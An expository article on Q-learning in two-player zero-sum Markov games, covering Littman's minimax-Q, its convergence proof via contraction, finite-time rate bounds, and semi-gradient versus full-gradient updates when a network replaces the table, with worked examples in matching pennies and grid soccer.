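# Q-learning with function approximation in two-player games: gradient updates, coupled value networks and the limits of convergence guarantees

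## Two-player games and the value functions that describe them

Q-learning is a method that lets a computer program learn to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate a little after each step. Watkins introduced the method in 1989. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions rather than from examples of correct actions.

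The original version of Q-learning has one learner, an environment that follows fixed rules, and a table with one entry for each situation and action. Under those conditions, the estimates provably converge to the correct values. Many problems do not meet these conditions. In a board game or a football match, a second player acts in the same environment and may also be learning, and there are so many situations that programmers replace the table with a neural network or some other adjustable function. A version of Q-learning for two strictly opposed players still provably converges if it uses a table. Without the table, the original proof no longer applies, and researchers are still working out what they can prove instead.

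### One learner and a table

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a), and a probability P(s'|s,a) of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. Littman also interprets γ as the probability that play continues after the current move in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the 1994 paper that extended Q-learning to two-player games.

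A policy π is the learner's rule for acting, where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onward, and its Q-function Q(s,a) is the same sum when the learner takes action a first and follows the policy afterward. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Q-learning tries to learn the Q-function of the best policy, because the learner can then act optimally just by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

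Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s'. It then changes one entry of the table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The term max_a' Q(s',a') is the current estimate of what the next state is worth, assuming the learner acts as well as it can from there. The learner multiplies this term by the discount factor γ and adds the reward it just received to get the target, a new estimate of Q(s,a). The error is the target minus the old Q(s,a), and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once. If the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, the error is 2.6, and the new entry is 2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 2.26. The target depends on another entry of the same table, which may itself be wrong. Building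 a target from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping.

Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the table converges to the optimal values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. But the max in the target is based on the assumption that only chance and the learner's own choice determine what happens next, and this is false when there is an opponent.

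### Adding an opponent

A Markov game, or stochastic game in the older literature, is a Markov decision process with more than one player. In each state s, player 1 chooses an action a and player 2 chooses an action b at the same moment, neither seeing the other's choice. The pair determines both the reward r(s,a,b) and the probabilities P(s'|s,a,b) of the next state. In the zero-sum case player 1 receives r and player 2 receives −r, so one number describes both interests: player 1 tries to make the discounted sum of r as large as possible, and player 2 tries to make it as small as possible. (In a general-sum game the two rewards may be related in any way, and each player needs a value function of its own.)

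Littman points out that this model includes two older models as special cases. If player 2 has only one action, it is an ordinary Markov decision process. If there is only one state, it is a matrix game, the basic object of game theory, in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the entry at that row and column is player 1's payoff.

Player 1 follows policy μ and player 2 follows policy ν. In each state, a policy gives a probability distribution over actions, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, or a pure strategy if it puts all the probability on one action. V(s; μ, ν) is the expected discounted sum of r from state s when the players follow μ and ν.

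### Joint values and own-action values

With two players there are two ways to attach values to actions, and much of the behavior of two-player Q-learning depends on which of them a learner uses. The joint Q-function scores pairs of actions:

Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) V(s'; μ, ν)

This is player 1's expected return if the players begin with a and b and then go back to μ and ν. The own-action Q-functions score only what one player does:

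q1(s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,a,b)

q2(s,b) = −Σ_a μ(a|s) Q(s,a,b)

q1 is the joint function averaged over player 2's policy, and q2 is the negative of the joint function averaged over player 1's policy, because player 2 receives −r. Each player wants its own q to be large. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the same joint and averaged functions and calls the averaged one the local Q-function.

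Matching pennies, about the smallest zero-sum game there is, makes the difference visible. Each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a point if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. Play ends after one round, so the joint Q-values are simply the payoffs:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1 | +1 |

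If player 2 shows heads 70% of the time, then q1(heads) = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and q1(tails) = −0.4. If player 2 instead shows heads 30% of the time, these two own-action values swap, even though the joint table stays the same. The action that looks best for player 1 then changes from heads to tails.

Averaging also loses information. In matching pennies, if player 2 mixes evenly, q1 is 0 for both of player 1's actions, as it would be in a game where every payoff is 0. Player 1 could not tell the two games apart from the own-action values alone.

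Own-action values are still worth using because, while player 2's policy stays fixed, player 1 faces a single-agent problem. Its reward for action a is Σ_b ν(b|s) r(s,a,b), its transition probabilities are Σ_b ν(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b), and q1 is the Q-function of that Markov decision process. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) treats games with any number of players in the same way and calls each player's problem "marginalized". A player can therefore run the single-agent update on its own actions and rewards without observing the opponent's actions. The joint update also requires the opponent's action b, and its table is larger by a factor equal to the number of the opponent's actions.

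But the opponent's policy ν usually changes, and q1 changes with it because ν sets the averaging weights, as in matching pennies. In a game with several states, q1 also changes because the joint function contains V(s'; μ, ν), so the joint function of a particular pair of policies changes too. The optimal joint function does not depend on either player's current policy, which makes it the natural one to learn. Defining it takes some care, since "optimal" has to allow for an opponent.

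### Why an optimal player may have to randomize

A single learner never needs to randomize. Its expected return is an average of Q-values weighted by its action probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest value, so always choosing the best action is at least as good as any mixture. Every finite Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, as Chen, Chi and colleagues note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

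This reasoning fails in matching pennies. If player 1 always shows the same side, an opponent who notices will show the other, and player 1 will lose every round. Suppose instead that player 1 shows heads with probability p. Its expected payoff is 2p − 1 if player 2 shows heads and 1 − 2p if player 2 shows tails. The smaller of the two is −|2p − 1|, which reaches its maximum of 0 when p is one half. Player 1 can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by flipping the coin, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

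The matrix-game value is the general form of this calculation. Take the joint Q-values in state s as a payoff matrix, and define

val Q(s) = max_x min_b Σ_a x(a) Q(s,a,b)

where x ranges over player 1's mixed strategies. It is the largest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee in that state, whatever player 2 does. The minimum needs to run only over player 2's pure actions, since once player 1's mixture is on the table player 2 is in the position of a single learner and gains nothing by mixing. A linear program computes val: maximize a number v, subject to the condition that x earns at least v against each action b. Von Neumann's minimax theorem adds that player 2 can hold player 1 down to the same number, so the order of the max and the min does not matter.

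With val in place of the single learner's max, the optimal joint Q-function is the one that satisfies

Q*(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) val Q*(s')

The rules of the game fully determine Q*. If player 1 knows Q*, they solve one small matrix game in the current state and play the resulting mixed strategy.

Players may need to randomize when they choose moves at the same time. In turn-based games such as backgammon, Littman notes, some deterministic policy always does as well as any random one, because each player sees the opponent's last move before choosing. Littman's example of simultaneous play is a simplified soccer game on a grid. An attacker with a defender directly in the way can either wait or sidestep. If the attacker always makes the same choice, the defender can block it forever, so the attacker must pick between the two at random to be sure of an opening.

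Own-action values work badly when the equilibrium is mixed. At the even mixture in matching pennies, q1(heads) and q1(tails) are equal, because a player doing its best would put no weight on a worse action. A player who has learned these values perfectly and follows the usual rule of choosing the action with the highest value therefore finds a tie. Breaking the tie leaves the player with a pure strategy, which loses every round to an opponent who has learned to predict it.

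### Best responses, Nash equilibrium and the Nash gap

A best response to ν is a policy for player 1 that maximizes V(s; μ, ν) with ν fixed, and a best response to μ is a policy for player 2 that minimizes it with μ fixed. Finding either one is a single-agent problem, so a deterministic best response always exists. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (μ*, ν*) in which each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by deviating alone.

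Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, he also gave the first proof that two-player zero-sum Markov games have an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Such a game may have several equilibria, but *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes that they all have the same value. In state s, that value is val Q*(s).

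The result holds because one can solve a matrix game in each state, with the values of later states already included in the payoffs. It does not follow directly from the minimax theorem for matrices, as Ding (2026) explains in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*. The payoff in a matrix game is linear in each player's probabilities separately, but this linearity is lost in a Markov game because a policy also affects which states come up later.

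Learners may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* applies replicator dynamics, a model in which players shift probability toward actions that are doing better than their average, to matching pennies. In zero-sum games, the time average of many such processes approaches equilibrium, but the play itself need not settle. In matching pennies, arbitrarily small noise can make play completely unpredictable, even though the game has a very simple equilibrium.

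The usual measure of how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium is the Nash gap, or exploitability:

Gap(s; μ, ν) = max_μ' V(s; μ', ν) − min_ν' V(s; μ, ν')

Adding and subtracting V(s; μ, ν) splits the gap into what player 1 could gain by switching to a best response and what player 2 could gain by doing the same. Neither part can be negative, and both are zero only at an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time and player 2 shows heads half the time. The expected score is 0, the same as at equilibrium, so the score alone doesn't reveal that player 1's strategy is exploitable. But player 2 could switch to always showing tails and win an average of 0.4 points a round. Player 1 has nothing to gain by switching, so the gap is 0.4 and comes entirely from player 1's uneven mix.

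Published gaps are not always comparable. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) adds the two players' gains and reports the worst state, while *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* averages over starting states. Chen and colleagues take the larger of the two gains instead of the sum, which can make the gap as little as half the size. Large games have a more serious problem, because nobody can compute an exact best response. Ding's video game experiments instead train a new opponent against the frozen policy, and if that opponent learns poorly, the policy looks harder to exploit than it is.

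### How fast the table grows

Everything so far assumes the learner can store Q(s,a,b) for every state and pair of actions. Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, count how many values that requires in a version of Littman's soccer game. Two players stand on different squares of a grid, one has the ball, and each player has five actions: move in one of four directions or stand still.

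On a 4 by 4 grid, there are 16 × 15 ways to place the players and two possible owners of the ball, which makes 480 states. Each player has five actions, so each state has 25 action pairs and the table has 12,000 entries. A 40 by 40 grid has 100 times as many cells, but its table has 127,920,000 entries, more than 10,000 times as many. The state includes both players' positions, so the number of states grows roughly with the square of the number of cells.

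Own-action tables reduce the size by a factor of five here, but they still need more than 25 million entries per player. A modern computer can easily store even 128 million numbers, but learning them is harder. Each update changes only one entry, so a learner has to visit every entry many times, including those for situations that rarely come up. Lagoudakis and Parr remark that two players moving at random on the large grid would mostly wander about, seldom meeting and seldom scoring. Soccer on a grid is still a small problem, and in larger ones the state may be a screen image, or an action may be a steering angle that can take any value in a range. No table of workable size exists for such problems, so the learner needs a function that generalizes from one situation to similar ones.

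## The tabular minimax update and why it converges

When a game is small enough for a table, Littman's minimax-Q algorithm can learn the optimal joint Q-function Q* by trial and error, without knowing the transition probabilities. Its convergence proof is short and rests on five conditions. Neural networks, continuous actions and opponents with goals of their own each break at least one of these conditions.

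### The update and its linear program

Minimax-Q keeps the Q-learning update and puts the matrix-game value where the max was. After player 1 plays a, player 2 plays b, and the game moves from s to s' with reward r, the learner changes one entry:

Q(s,a,b) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,b) + α [ r + γ val Q(s') ]

The learner gets val Q(s') from the linear program for the matrix-game value, whose unknowns are a number v and a probability x(a) for each of player 1's actions:

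maximize v

subject to Σ_a x(a) Q(s',a,b) ≥ v for every action b, with Σ_a x(a) = 1 and every x(a) ≥ 0

The x that attains the largest v is the mixed strategy to play in s'. In Littman's soccer game, the linear program has six unknowns and one inequality for each of the opponent's five actions. After every update, Littman's learner solves the program again for state s and stores the resulting strategy. It draws its moves from that strategy, except that one time in five it picks an action uniformly at random so that it keeps trying every action.

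### One update by hand

Suppose the reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state has these joint Q-values:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 3 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 0 | 2 |

If player 1 plays top with probability x, it earns 3x on average against left and 2 − x against right. The first rises with x and the second falls, so the smaller is largest where they meet, at x = 1/2, where both equal 1.5. If player 2 plays left with probability y, player 1 earns 1 + 2y on average from top and 2 − 2y from bottom. These are equal at y = 1/4, where both are again 1.5. Player 1 can guarantee 1.5 and player 2 can hold player 1 to 1.5, so that is the matrix-game value. The target is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. With an old entry of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new entry is 1.035.

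A learner that considers only pure strategies gets a different target. Top guarantees 1 and bottom guarantees 0, so the best pure guarantee is 1 and the target is 0.9. This is correct if player 2 sees player 1's move before replying, as in a game where player 1 moves first. When the players move together it is too pessimistic, because player 2 can't react to a draw it hasn't seen. (If player 2 had to move first instead, it would play right, player 1 would answer with bottom, and the value would be 2.)

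The largest entry is 3, which gives a target of 2.7. That is correct only if player 2 chooses left whenever player 1 chooses top. This target suits two players who share a reward, which is a general-sum case. In a zero-sum game it is too high, and the error spreads because the inflated entry becomes part of the payoff matrix one move earlier.

The matrix also shows a drawback of the guarantee. Against an opponent who always plays left, player 1 could earn 3 by always playing top. The even mixture earns 1.5 against either column, so it gains nothing from the opponent's mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a sacrifice of rationality, because minimax-Q plays its equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit.

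Littman's soccer experiment compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning over the learner's own actions. Littman used each method to train two policies on a 4-by-5 grid, one against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same kind. Each policy trained for a million steps. In 100,000 steps against a random player, the Q-learner that had trained against a random opponent finished 11,300 games and won 99.4% of them. The minimax-Q learner with the same training won 99.3% of its games but finished only 6,500.

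Littman then froze each policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against these challengers, and the two Q-learning policies never scored. An optimal policy would have broken even, so the minimax-Q learners had not finished learning, but they were much harder to exploit than the Q-learners. Littman argues that continued adaptation is no substitute for a safe fixed strategy, because a devious opponent could lead an adapting player into bad habits and then exploit them.

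### Why the estimates converge

The proof starts with a single matrix. If no entry changes by more than d, the matrix-game value changes by no more than d. To see this, let matrix C differ from matrix B by at most d in every entry, and let player 1 use in C the mixture that is optimal in B. Its expected payoff against any column is a weighted average of entries, each at most d lower than in B. So the mixture earns at least val B − d, and val C can't be smaller than that. Swapping B and C gives the other direction:

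|val B − val C| ≤ max |B(a,b) − C(a,b)|

In the example above, raising the 3 to 3.4 increases the value only from 1.5 to about 1.55. Raising all four entries by 0.4 increases it by exactly 0.4, so no tighter general bound is possible. Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar (2019) prove the same inequality algebraically in *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*.

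Next comes the whole table. The minimax Bellman operator H turns one table into another:

(HQ)(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) val Q(s')

Apply H to two tables Q and Q' and subtract. The rewards cancel, and what remains is γ times an average of the differences val Q(s') − val Q'(s'). None of these exceeds the largest difference between the two tables, so

‖HQ − HQ'‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q'‖

where ‖·‖ is the maximum norm, the largest absolute value of any entry. H is therefore a contraction. It can't have two fixed points, because applying H would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. Its single fixed point is Q*. Each application multiplies the worst error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes 44 applications to cut the error to a hundredth. Shapley solved games with known rules by an iteration of this kind.

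A learner can't apply H because it doesn't know P. Instead, it observes one next state s', drawn from P, and uses the target r + γ val Q(s'), which equals (HQ)(s,a,b) on average. Each update therefore moves Q(s,a,b) a fraction α of the way toward (HQ)(s,a,b), plus noise with mean zero. The noise cancels in the long run if the learning rates for each entry meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, which require an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the estimate recover from any starting point, while the finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise finite. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit to an entry satisfies both conditions.

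Littman's experiment used a learning rate that shrank by a constant factor every step, from 1 to 0.01 over a million steps. Even if that schedule ran forever, the rates would sum to only about 217,000, so the convergence theorem, which requires an infinite sum, doesn't cover it.

Diddigi and colleagues analyze a version of minimax-Q that updates every table entry in each round, but a player in a real game updates one entry per move and relies on others that may be long out of date. Littman and Szepesvári (1996) proved in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* that minimax-Q still converges to Q* with probability 1.

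The convergence argument is simplest without noise. Suppose every entry is within D of its correct value. Then the average target for any entry is within γD of the correct value, however stale the other entries are. Each update therefore moves an entry toward a value within γD of the correct one and never leaves it more than D away. Once the learner has updated every entry often enough, all errors are at most roughly γD, and the same argument applies with this smaller bound. The learner can update entries in any order because a bound in the maximum norm limits the error of each entry separately. Szepesvári and Littman (1999) generalized this idea in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They showed how to prove that a method that updates one entry at a time converges by checking a simpler method that updates all entries at once.

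A nearly correct table also gives a nearly optimal policy. Suppose every entry is within ε of Q* and player 1 plays the mixtures that the linear program returns. In any state the mixture loses at most 2ε, one ε because player 1 solved a slightly wrong matrix and another because the true payoffs may be lower than the table's. The discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, errors of up to 0.01 in the table can lower player 1's guaranteed return by up to 0.2.

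### The five premises

The argument uses five premises.

1. Every entry has its own parameter. Changing Q(s,a,b) leaves the rest of the table alone, so correcting one entry can't spoil another. A function with fewer parameters than entries doesn't have this property.

2. The operator contracts in the maximum norm. This requires a discount factor below 1 and a next-state value that never changes by more than its inputs do. Littman and Szepesvári note that the max, the min, the mean and the median all qualify, but the Boltzmann-weighted average does not. That average gives larger values exponentially more weight, so when a value rises, its weight rises too.

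3. The operator does not change as the players' policies change. H contains only the rewards, the transition probabilities and val. The opponent can play well, play at random or change style halfway through, and Q* stays the same. Own-action values lack this stability.

4. The learner visits every state and action pair for ever. Here a pair means one action from each player, and player 1 controls only its own half.

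5. The learner can solve the matrix game in each state. With a handful of actions this takes a small linear program, but the learner needs one for every step.

The fourth premise is partly a condition on the opponent, who has to keep trying bad moves so that player 1 can learn what they lead to. In Littman's experiment, the minimax-Q learner trained against another learner did slightly better than the one trained against random play, although in principle the choice of training opponent makes no difference. Littman explains that a strong opponent steers training toward the important parts of the state space. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021) observe in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that most established learning rules for Markov games require coordination between the players, and they see such rules more as ways of computing an equilibrium than as something self-interested players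 would naturally do.

Large games break the fourth premise even when both players are willing, because training has to stop long before the learner has seen every state. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, show that the resulting policy can do much worse than its Q-values imply. If the learner never tried the opponent's most damaging reply, the Q-values don't account for it. They therefore use a known set of opponent policies to choose which situations to explore, so that the final table gives guarantees that hold at least against those opponents, though not against all others. They demonstrate this on Atlatl, a strategy game with too many states to explore fully on modest hardware.

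Anderson and colleagues study games in which only one player can act in each state, which makes the fifth premise easy to satisfy. Pure strategies are enough, so the learner takes a max over the actions of the player to move and flips the sign of the next value when the turn passes to the other player. For simultaneous games, Littman was already worried in 1994 about solving a linear program in the innermost loop, and suggested that approximate solutions might be enough because the matrices change slowly from one update to the next.

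The discount factor in the second premise also matters because, as Littman notes, some Markov games have no optimal strategy without it, since it is often best to put off a risky move indefinitely. This is less of a problem in games that are certain to end. Anderson and colleagues prove convergence without discounting for deterministic turn games that finish in finite time.

### How fast it converges

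The convergence theorem says nothing about speed. Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, gave what Lee believed to be the first error bound for minimax-Q after a finite number of steps. Lee assumes a constant learning rate α and rewards between −1 and 1. At every step the state and both actions are a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, instead of following on from the previous move. Let N be the number of entries in the table, and let d_min and d_max be the probabilities of drawing the rarest and the most common entry. After k steps, the expected size of the largest error is at most

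27 d_max N √α / ( d_min^(3/2) (1 − γ)^(5/2) ) + terms that shrink in proportion to ρ^(k/2) or faster

with ρ = 1 − α d_min (1 − γ).

The second part decays exponentially. The first part is a floor, because with a constant learning rate noise keeps entering the updates. Halving the floor takes a learning rate four times smaller, which moves ρ closer to 1 and makes learning about four times slower. The number of steps needed to reach an error of ε therefore grows like 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor.

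The dependence on the size of the game is much worse. If every entry is equally likely, solving the bound for k gives on the order of N⁴/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) steps. Littman's small soccer game has 760 states with 25 action pairs in each, so N = 19,000, and with γ = 0.9 the bound requires more than 10²³ steps. Littman's learners were hard to beat after 10⁶ steps. The bound proves a rate at which the error falls, but it is no use for estimating training time.

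Lee's method comes from control theory. It treats the errors in the table as a system that switches between linear rules, depending on which actions currently attain the max and the min. Lee bounds this system between an upper and a lower system with the same noise, and shows that both settle near zero. In single-agent Q-learning the lower system can be linear, which makes it easy to analyze. The mixture of max and min makes this impossible here, so Lee compares each of the two bounding systems with a linear one and bounds the difference. Lee gives the details for games in which player 2 sees player 1's move, and states that simultaneous games need only minor adjustments.

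There has been little progress on the rate since. Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game*, call the finite-time analysis of minimax-Q "largely underexplored" and credit only Jeong and Lee with addressing it. Jeong and Lee use the same switching method and also cover a smoothed version of the algorithm. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) continues this line of work, but for a single learner. The assumption of fresh draws at every step may be the easiest to remove. *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (2020) gives finite-time bounds for one-entry-at-a-time updates with any operator that contracts in a weighted maximum norm. The minimax operator meets that condition, although the paper applies its result to ordinary Q-learning.

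Others have changed the update to make it faster. Diddigi and colleagues mix the value of the current state into the target, with a weight w that can exceed 1:

w [ r + γ val Q(s') ] + (1 − w) val Q(s)

The contraction factor becomes 1 − w(1 − γ), which is smaller than γ when w is above 1. The table entries converge to different numbers, but each state's matrix-game value stays the same. However, w can exceed 1 only if every action pair in every state has some chance of leaving the state unchanged. If that chance is always at least 0.2 and γ = 0.9, w can go up to about 1.22. The factor then drops from 0.9 to 0.88, which cuts the number of iterations by about a fifth when the rules are known. Shreyas and Vijesh (2024), in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, build the target from several successive moves and prove convergence with probability 1,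 but give no rate.

Other algorithms have much better rates if they can use a simulator, a program that returns a random next state for any state and pair of actions the learner chooses. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) proves that every algorithm needs at least on the order of |S|(|A| + |B|)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where |S|, |A| and |B| are the numbers of states and of each player's actions. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) restates the corresponding upper bound for a learner that estimates the transition probabilities and then solves the estimated game. This learner needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for every state and pair of actions, so its total grows with |A| × |B| instead of |A| + |B|. In the soccer game, |A| × |B| is 25 and |A| + |B| is 10.

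*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) removes this gap for games that last a fixed number of moves H, with an algorithm that needs on the order of H⁴|S|(|A| + |B|)/ε² samples. Minimax-Q can't achieve that scaling with |A| + |B| because it has to try all |A| × |B| joint actions in every state at least once.

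## Gradient updates when a network replaces the table

The learner replaces the table with a function Q(s,a,b;w), where w is a list of adjustable numbers called weights. The function may be a neural network or a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the situation. To correct a joint Q-value, the learner computes how each weight affects that value and then adjusts the weights, instead of overwriting a table entry.

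### The semi-gradient update

After a move from s to s' with actions a and b and reward r, the target is the same as in minimax-Q, y = r + γ val Q(s';w). The squared error is

L(w) = ½ [ y − Q(s,a,b;w) ]²

If y were a fixed number, as in ordinary curve fitting, the steepest way to reduce L would be to move w in the direction of the gradient ∇Q(s,a,b;w), in proportion to the error. (The gradient lists how fast Q changes with each weight.) With learning rate α, this gives

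w ← w + α [ r + γ val Q(s';w) − Q(s,a,b;w) ] ∇Q(s,a,b;w)

The target y depends on the weights w through val Q(s';w), but the update treats y as fixed when taking the gradient, so it is called a semi-gradient update. Gautam and colleagues use it for weighted sums of features, and *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses it for neural networks and adds a projection step.

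If Q is a weighted sum of features, Q(s,a,b;w) = φ(s,a,b)·w, then its gradient with respect to w is the feature vector φ(s,a,b). With one-hot features, each table entry has its own feature, equal to 1 for that entry and 0 for all others. Each weight is then a table entry, the update changes only the weight for (s,a,b), and the rule is exactly minimax-Q.

Most features apply to many entries at once. An update at (s,a,b) with error δ then changes the value of any other triple (s̃,ã,b̃) by

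α δ φ(s̃,ã,b̃)·φ(s,a,b)

Suppose that in grid soccer the value of one pair of actions is w₀ + w₁d, where d is the attacker's distance from the goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The features are then 1 and d. If the learner finds an error of 1 at d = 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the value there rises by 0.1 × (1 + 0.25) = 0.125. The value at d = 0.25, which the learner did not visit, also rises, by 0.1 × (1 + 0.125) = 0.1125. This generalization is useful if the two situations are alike, but otherwise correcting one value can introduce an error in the other. The tabular proof avoids this problem because every table entry has its own parameter.

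The update can also move the target. Suppose the state at d = 0.25 is the next state s' and its equilibrium consists of the same two actions. The update raises Q(s,a,b) by 0.125, but it also raises the target by 0.9 × 0.1125, or about 0.101, so the error shrinks by only 0.024. With other features, the target can move further than the value does, so the error grows and a semi-gradient learner can diverge.

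### Why it is not gradient descent on a loss

Every small enough step of gradient descent on a fixed loss lowers that loss, so the loss measures progress. An update rule has such a loss only if the effect of weight 1 on the average update of weight 2 equals the effect of weight 2 on the average update of weight 1. This is because the average update must be the negative gradient of the loss, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

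Consider a single learner with one action and two states, each with its own table entry. The first state always leads to the second, and then play ends. The two updates are proportional to

r₁ + γV₂ − V₁ and r₂ − V₂

V₂ affects the update of V₁ at the rate γ, but V₁ has no effect on the update of V₂. In gradient descent on any loss function, these two effects would be equal, so even tabular Q-learning is not gradient descent. The tabular convergence proof doesn't need a loss because it relies on a contraction.

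If the second state led back to the first, the second update would be proportional to r₂ + γV₁ − V₂. Both effects would then equal γ, and the rule would pass the test. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (Ollivier, 2018) proves a general form of this result for a learner evaluating a fixed policy. If the policy is reversible, meaning that in the long run the learner moves from s to s' as often as from s' to s, the average semi-gradient update is true gradient descent, even for a neural network. The loss combines errors in the values with errors in the differences between the values of neighboring states.

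Ollivier describes reversibility as quite restrictive and sees the result as useful mainly for navigation, where a learner can retrace its steps. Soccer is not reversible, because players cannot undo a goal. The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but the strategies that determine val Q(s';w) change whenever the weights do.

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, describe the general case using a loss with two sets of weights, one for the target and one for the prediction. While the target weights stay fixed, this is an ordinary regression loss. A semi-gradient step is a gradient descent step on this loss, but the new weights are then used in the target too, which changes the loss. For a single learner with a very wide two-layer network, they prove convergence if the pull toward the minimum of the current loss is stronger than the drift of that minimum.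 To strengthen the pull, they add random noise to the updates and a penalty on large weights, which makes the learned values slightly inaccurate. Deep Q-networks use a target network for a related purpose, keeping the target weights fixed for many steps at a time.

### The gradient of a matrix-game value

The alternative is to differentiate the whole squared error, including the target. Writing δ for the error r + γ val Q(s';w) − Q(s,a,b;w), the full-gradient update is

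w ← w + α δ [ ∇Q(s,a,b;w) − γ ∇val Q(s';w) ]

This needs the gradient of val, which is the solution of a linear program rather than an explicit formula. Gross (1954), in *The derivatives of the value of a game*, proved that the value has a left and a right derivative with respect to each payoff, and that both depend only on the optimal strategies. Mills gave the general rule in 1956, which Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024), in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*, restate and extend to games with many states. If the payoff matrix A changes to A + εB for a small ε, the value changes at a rate equal to the value of the game B, with both players restricted to strategies that are optimal in A. If each player has only one such strategy, x for player 1 and y for player 2, the players have nothing left to choose, and the rate is the average of B under x and y. Therefore

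∇val Q(s';w) = Σ_a Σ_b x(a) y(b) ∇Q(s',a,b;w)

In the minimax-Q example, with payoffs 3 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row, player 1 plays each row half the time and player 2 plays left a quarter of the time. The gradient therefore gives these weights to the four entries:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 1/8 | 3/8 |

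If the 3 rises to 3.4, the gradient estimate of the rise in value is 0.4/8 = 0.05. The true rise is about 0.045 because the players also adjust their strategies, but this adjustment has no first-order effect. Both rows earn 1.5 against player 2's mixture, so player 1 gains nothing by changing its mixture slightly, and the same is true of player 2.

The formula requires each player to have a unique optimal strategy. *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) gives a sufficient condition for square matrices: if the strategies computed from the inverse of the matrix give every action a positive probability, they are the only optimal ones. The 2 by 2 matrix meets this condition. But a function whose weights all start at zero gives every pair of actions the same value, so every strategy is optimal.

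Near such ties, the gradient can change sharply even when the value does not. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) contains a game with four actions per player and a parameter t, whose value is always 0. At t = 0, a player can play optimally by putting any probability from 1/3 to 2/3 on the first action and the rest on the second. For every t above 0, the only optimal strategy has probabilities in the ratio 2 : 1 : t : 0. A linear program solver might return an even split at t = 0 and almost exactly 2/3 and 1/3 at t = 0.001. A tiny change in the network's output can therefore make the gradient's weights jump.

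### What the full gradient gains and costs

The full-gradient method is also called the residual method because it minimizes the Bellman residual, the difference between Q and the Bellman operator applied to Q. Its main advantage is that the loss it minimizes is fixed. In the soccer example, the full-gradient step shrinks the error by α times the squared length of φ(s,a,b) − γφ(s',a,b), which can't be negative. With a small enough learning rate, a step never increases the error it corrects.

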